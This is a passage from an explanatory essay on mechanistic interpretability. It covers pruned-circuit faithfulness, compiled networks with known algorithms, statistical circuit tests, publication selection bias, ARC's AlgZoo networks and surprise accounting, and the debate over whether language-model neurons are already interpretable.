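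All 75 circuits also did better than 100 random circuits of the same size. That is a weak test, because the random connections did not have to form a path from input to output. How the team scored the circuits mattered much more. Apparent accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when the team kept every outgoing connection of each selected component instead of only the connections in the circuit.

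### Readable circuits the network doesn't use

If ordinary networks have too many overlapping pathways, researchers can train networks with fewer. In 2025, Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most of the weights were zero, then pruned them further to find the circuit for a given task. The circuits were smaller than those from ordinary transformers and much easier to understand.

A later replication confirmed most of this, but found that the pruned circuits could behave differently from the full network. One test used a nonsense task. The correct next word was "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman, a pattern no text would have taught the network. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" needed only about ten nodes, but pruning should not have found a circuit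 for the nonsense task at all.

Other circuits performed the task differently from the full network. In the full network, one attention head attended back to the person's name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every word, and the circuit worked because the remaining parts of the head responded almost only to names. Pruning also changed what some nodes responded to. One node responded to men's names in the full network but to women's names, with the opposite sign, in the pruned circuit.

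The clearest failure was in sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. The pruning data always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. On new sentences with two men or two women, the full network was right 81% of the time, so it can't have been relying on that shortcut. Many of the pruned circuits got almost all of these sentences wrong.

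Pruning can fail like this because it is a kind of training. It searches an enormous number of subsets of the network's parts for one that gives the right outputs, and it can combine parts in ways the full network never does. The replication also replaced removed activations with zeros, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful than replacing them with averages. The results are therefore evidence against this way of pruning, but they don't settle whether sparse training makes networks easier to understand.

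### What rules out the rivals

Some readings are still better than others. The sentences with two men or two women exposed the false shortcut immediately, because they were not in the data used for pruning. Held-out cases like these are most useful when two readings make different predictions about them.

Interventions can also rule out rival explanations. In the four-neuron XOR network, setting neuron 1 to 1 when both inputs are 0 raises the output to 0.5 and changes the answer to 1. If the network used only neurons 3 and 4, the output would not change. Setting neuron 3 to 1 rules out the other two-neuron circuit in the same way, which leaves the correct explanation, that the network uses all four neurons.

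*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves a similar result for a network with two redundant pathways. It also proves that adding experiments can only reduce the set of explanations that fit perfectly. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the competing explanations. The paper, which comes from the same research unit as the XOR study, recommends reporting all the explanations that the evidence allows instead of picking one, and it doesn't conclude that the search for mechanisms is hopeless.

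Restricting the candidate explanations also helps. The formula for the logits in modular addition had only five adjustable coefficients, compared with thousands of possible labels for six neurons. Compact proofs are even stricter.

### Networks with known algorithms

If none of 100 random networks scores as high as the trained one, the false positive rate against random networks is probably below 3%, the figure for strong controls in the worked example of Bayes' rule. But a network that adds perfectly must contain some way of adding, so the serious alternative to a proposed algorithm is a different algorithm. Testing random networks doesn't measure how often a different algorithm would pass the same tests. In the dispute over permutation groups, networks that could not have been using cosets passed the experiments meant to confirm that a network uses them.

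To measure that kind of error, researchers need networks whose algorithm they already know, which they can make by compiling a program into a transformer's weights. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four do this by sorting the list and two by counting. Sun and Toneva then generated 100 variants of each program, with different weights and architectures, all at least 96% accurate.

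Their method compares the activations of two networks without identifying what either one computes. The score is near 1 if the networks seem to share an algorithm and near 0 if they don't. Networks with the same program scored high, while the average was 0.43 between different sorting programs and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method can therefore distinguish algorithms that give the same answers, at least in networks built by hand.

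The results were also encouraging for trained networks, which are messier. On indirect object identification, GPT-2 models scored 0.73 when compared with each other, Pythia models scored 0.92, and comparisons between the two families scored 0.13. Earlier circuit studies had also found that the two families use different circuits.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used compiled networks to check a set of statistical tests. They asked three questions about a circuit:

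- *Equivalence*: are the circuit and the full model equally likely to do better on a random example?
- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, is the performance of what remains unrelated to that of the full model?
- *Minimality*: does every connection in the circuit matter more than one added at random?

They applied the tests to two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found in trained models. One of the four completes a Python function's documentation, and another finishes a phrase like "from 1973 to 19" with a later year.

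| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits are a useful positive control because they show that a real circuit can pass. The failures are less damning than they look, because the tests compare each circuit with an ideal, and all four circuits in the study were far better than random parts of the model. A pass is weaker evidence when the sample is small, because a circuit passes unless the data show a clear violation.

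### Thresholds and assumptions in writing

Researchers who choose a test after seeing their results can usually find one that their interpretation passes. Fixing the tests beforehand prevents this, but only if the interpretation could fail them. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) set four numerical thresholds for an explanation of a small transformer that tracks nested brackets. One test compared the network's predictions with those of the proposed algorithm, and the error was 1.74 times the limit. The network passed the other three trivially, because McCann had built the detailed description from the network's own weights, so those tests in effect compared the network with itself.

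The same thresholds were more informative when McCann applied the description to networks trained from other random starts. The predicted importance of each component had to correlate with its measured importance at above 0.99, but the correlations were only 0.52 to 0.69. McCann found that each network uses a rotated version of the same internal coordinates, and attributes the gap to this rotation. The original description might have counted as a success under a vaguer standard.

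Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, went further by recording their predictions before they read the data. They studied how small language models learn, and then lose, the rule that a girl's name calls for "she". All four of their predictions about which training runs would keep the rule came true. Some of their other predictions failed, including one that missed by just 0.008, which they still reported as a failure. They studied training rather than circuits, but a circuit study could record predictions about ablations or new inputs in the same way.

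Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose a less demanding standard: any paper that makes a causal claim about a network should state the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and say what would follow if they were false. None of the ten papers they examined had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. In a second audit, of 30 papers, two coders also found no such section, but they read only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely mention one. The coders also agreed only 57% of the time on how much a paper had disclosed.

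The sample is too small and too deliberately chosen to show how common the omission is, but Lin and Liu's lists of assumptions are useful however common it is. Their list for patching includes the assumption that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. A reader who saw that assumption stated in a paper would know to ask what happened when the researchers patched the whole activation.

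## Which networks get explained and which do not

Even when a paper states all its assumptions, researchers have chosen which network to study and whether to publish the result. They tend to pick tasks they already understand well, such as modular addition, permutations and Othello, and a team that spends months on a network and recognises nothing has little to write up. Both kinds of selection make learned circuits look closer to human algorithms than they would in a random sample of networks.

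### What happens when only matches are written up

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose people know a neat solution for one in ten of the tasks we could train a small network on. Suppose also that networks trained on those tasks match a known algorithm 60% of the time, and networks trained on the others 10% of the time. Among 100 tasks chosen at random, we would expect six matches from the first group and nine from the second.

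Suppose researchers run 100 studies, 90 of them on tasks with neat solutions. They find matches in 54 of those and in one of the other ten. They publish every match but only five of the 45 failures.

| Illustrative count | Matches | Failures | Share of matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks chosen at random | 15 | 85 | 15% |
| 100 tasks the researchers chose | 55 | 45 | 55% |
| Published studies | 55 | 5 | 92% |

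If researchers published none of their failed attempts to explain a network, the published success rate would be 100% whatever the true rate was. So we can't tell how typical the successes are unless we also know how many attempts failed.

Selection of this kind distorts our expectations about the next network, but it doesn't make any of the 55 matches false. The ablations of a modular addition network are just as convincing if 45 other projects failed. But a reader who used 92% as the prior probability of a match in the next network, when the right figure was 15%, would accept weak evidence far too easily.

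Researchers do publish some failures, in papers that also report a success. Wu's team said that 45 of their 100 S₅ networks did not fit their interpretation, and Zhong's team mentioned the non-circular solutions to modular addition that they left for later work. But these failures come from tasks on which somebody had already found a match, so we can't use them to estimate how often researchers find no match at all.

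### The argument over toy tasks

Critics have long complained that toy tasks with known answers make interpretability methods look better than they are. Räuker and colleagues argued this in a 2022 survey of interpretability research, and Stephen Casper, who worked on the survey, argued it again in a series of posts on interpretability for engineers. One of the hardest parts of explaining a network is thinking of the right hypothesis. Someone who already knows several ways to solve the task has much of that work done in advance, but has no such help with a network that does something nobody could write a program for.

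The usual reply is that known answers make checking possible. Researchers can compare every output of a modular addition network with the correct answer, and they can test an interpretability method on transformers compiled from known programs. If nobody understands the task, a researcher may misread the network and never find out.

Toy tasks are useful for testing interpretability methods because the right answer is already known. But success on these tasks doesn't show whether the circuits found there are typical of other networks.

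Both sides also tend to confuse knowing the correct outputs for a task with knowing how a network computes them. In modular addition, researchers knew the correct outputs but not how the network would compute them. Researchers can therefore still fail to explain a network trained on a toy task.

### A network with 432 parameters

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released AlgZoo, a collection of small networks, as a challenge to other researchers. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, fewer than many single neurons in a large language model. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the largest network ARC's researchers and collaborators believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into the next, which has 432, but did not fully understand it.

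Their best-studied task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For 3, 9, 7, the answer is the third position. The network is a recurrent one, which reads the numbers one at a time and updates its neurons after each:

new neuron values = ReLU(weighted sum of old neuron values + weights × latest number)

After the last number, another set of weights converts the neuron values into a logit for each position.

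| Neurons | Numbers in sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Fully understood |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less fully understood |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Not fully understood |

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one. A network with two neurons can find it perfectly if one neuron holds ReLU(second − first) and the other holds ReLU(first − second), since only one of these is above zero. ARC wrote down weights that do this. The trained network's decision instead depends on a × first − b × second, where the positive numbers a and b change between six regions of possible inputs. In four regions, it's enough to know which of a and b is larger. In the other two, they have to be almost equal, and they are, to within about one part in 2,048. From that figure the team calculated an error rate of about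 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate.

The 16-neuron network has too many regions to go through one by one, so the team looked for neurons with recognisable jobs. They found two that together track the largest number so far:

new neuron 2 = neuron 2 + neuron 4

new neuron 4 = ReLU(latest number − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

Neuron 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised it. (The real weights follow these formulas only approximately.) For the sequence 3, 5, 4, starting from zero, the values are:

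| Latest number | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Three more neurons compare the latest number with a maximum. One uses the maximum of all the numbers so far, and the other two each leave out one recent number. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest. In 3, 9, 7, leaving out 9 makes the maximum 7, the second-largest value, while leaving out 3 or 7 keeps it at 9.

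The team extended this idea into a handmade network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and gets 99% of sequences right. But it needs 22 neurons, and the trained network has 16, so the trained network can't be a copy of it. Most of the trained network's other 11 neurons have dense connections, and the team could not match them to anything in the handmade network. They also had no way to handle the errors in their approximations, which grow for more complex neurons.

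### What ARC counts as understanding

Five of the 16 neurons carry out steps that any programmer would recognise. Many researchers would have been fairly pleased with this result and could have reported it as a match. ARC's standard is much stricter, because it requires an explanation to yield an estimate of the network's accuracy from its weights, without running the network on examples and counting the right answers.

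The team judges such an estimate in two ways, one of which is to compare it with ordinary sampling. If running the network on random sequences gives a more precise figure for the same amount of computation, the explanation isn't yet good enough. Hilton writes that matching sampling on most of the larger networks in the collection would be "a major research breakthrough."

The stricter way is *surprise accounting*, which adds up everything in the explanation that could have turned out otherwise. A yes-or-no check with even odds adds one bit. For the two-neuron network, the signs and rough sizes of the weights add 14 bits, and comparing a with b in four regions adds 4. The near-equality in the other two regions adds about 22, because in each region two numbers have roughly a 1 in 2¹¹ chance of agreeing that closely. The total is about 40 bits. The team count a network as fully understood when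 its total is no larger than the amount of selection that training needed to produce the network, and they think it is plausible that this one qualifies. A list of thousands of special cases would fail this test even if every item were correct.

Few of the matches in earlier sections would meet this standard. The compact proofs for permutation networks probably come closest, since they also calculate accuracy from the weights, but they gave a strong guarantee for fewer than half of the networks. The failure on the 432-parameter network is therefore partly due to the high standard, and it doesn't mean the network contains nothing familiar.

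The failure to explain one of ARC's small networks counts against one interpretation of the famous matches, that any network small enough to inspect will have a neat solution. Modular addition may be unusually easy to explain because its symmetry separates the problem into waves. However, ARC chose its networks as hard test cases, so they are no more a random sample than the successes are, and the detailed account of failure covers only one of them.

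### Cammarata's case that networks are already legible

A selected example can also make networks look *less* intelligible than they are. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that this happened to the whole field. Cammarata worked on *Zoom In* and is now at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

Researchers came to believe that many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The favoured explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more features than neurons stores unrelated features in overlapping combinations of neurons. If so, what a neuron responds to depends partly on how the network happened to combine features, and researchers have to separate those features before they can study the network. Sparse autoencoders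 are one attempt to do that.

*Zoom In* illustrated superposition with a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, and the example helped persuade the field. Cammarata now says that it was the only such circuit the team showed and "the only one I ever saw." If the network had stored the car feature in those dog neurons, a later neuron should recover it, but on the new interpretation none does. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the right shape.

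Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image network from *Zoom In*, were easy to interpret. Cammarata reports in the essay that 99–100% of them were after improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Smaller versions had coarser concepts rather than neurons that combined unrelated things. For example, a smaller version had one neuron for all cars where a larger one had several for different kinds.

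For language models, the essay gives a rough estimate from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. About 90% of these sides had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

The essay includes the caveat that its percentages depend on where one sets thresholds, such as how closely related a neuron's uses must be to count as one job. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. Cammarata describes this as a branch that sprouts smaller branches, and seeing it happen during training is decent evidence that the uses are connected. But a critic could fairly call the first and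 last uses unrelated.

### The companion study and its critics

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November with more systematic tests of a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Its layers divide most of their MLP neurons into groups called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. When the team removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what drove each neuron and what used its output, and found that most neurons had either a single role or a dominant one.

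AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron. Using the description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The descriptions also made it possible to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. A vague or mistaken description would probably have failed this last test.

The 95% is less impressive, since random text is an easy comparison. Good descriptions also need a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that several methods produce plausible explanations even for random networks. Tigges and colleagues' analysis of neurons' roles includes baselines with random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons. This is the right kind of comparison for their main claim, because if an arbitrary mixture had as few roles as a neuron, finding few roles would be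 no reason to prefer neurons as the unit of study.

Independent work by Shone and Dunlap (2026), *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, supports the claim by looking at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

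The most detailed sceptical reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The reply also points out that the 92.2% figure leaves out an expert that is always active. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, rather than the 7.8% implied by the 92.2% figure.

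These results make the sparsity claim look weaker, particularly for models without experts. They don't address the claim that 90% of neuron sides have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

Other responses concern the scope of the claim. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used and whether the results hold for gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns the model has to learn from its context. This is the selection problem applied to inputs, since a model could well be legible on ordinary text and much less so on the inputs that cause trouble. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, accepts part of Cammarata's conclusion but expects superposition in the residual stream, which would make the connections between neurons hard to follow even if each neuron was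 clear.

### Legible parts and known algorithms

The evidence from Goodfire and from ARC conflicts less than the titles suggest, because a network can have neurons that are individually understandable and still lack a short explanation. ARC's researchers could describe five neurons of the 432-parameter network quite precisely but could not derive its accuracy. In the largest Gemma 3 model, even a perfect label for each of the 286,000 neurons it needs for a token would not explain how they combine.

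If Cammarata is right, neurons with recognisable jobs, such as curve detectors and the "even number" neurons in Llama, are typical of what networks contain. Finding one should then surprise us less, and we should be readier to believe such findings. But a neuron for the *Titanic* or for "do it yourself" matches a human concept, which doesn't show that the network uses a human algorithm. ARC's experience suggests that the famous cases of complete algorithms are untypical even among very small networks.

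Neither side has measured how often a network's method matches one that people already knew. Legible neurons would make that easier. Researchers could pick a model's behaviours at random, trace the neurons behind each one, and publish the result whether or not they recognised the method.
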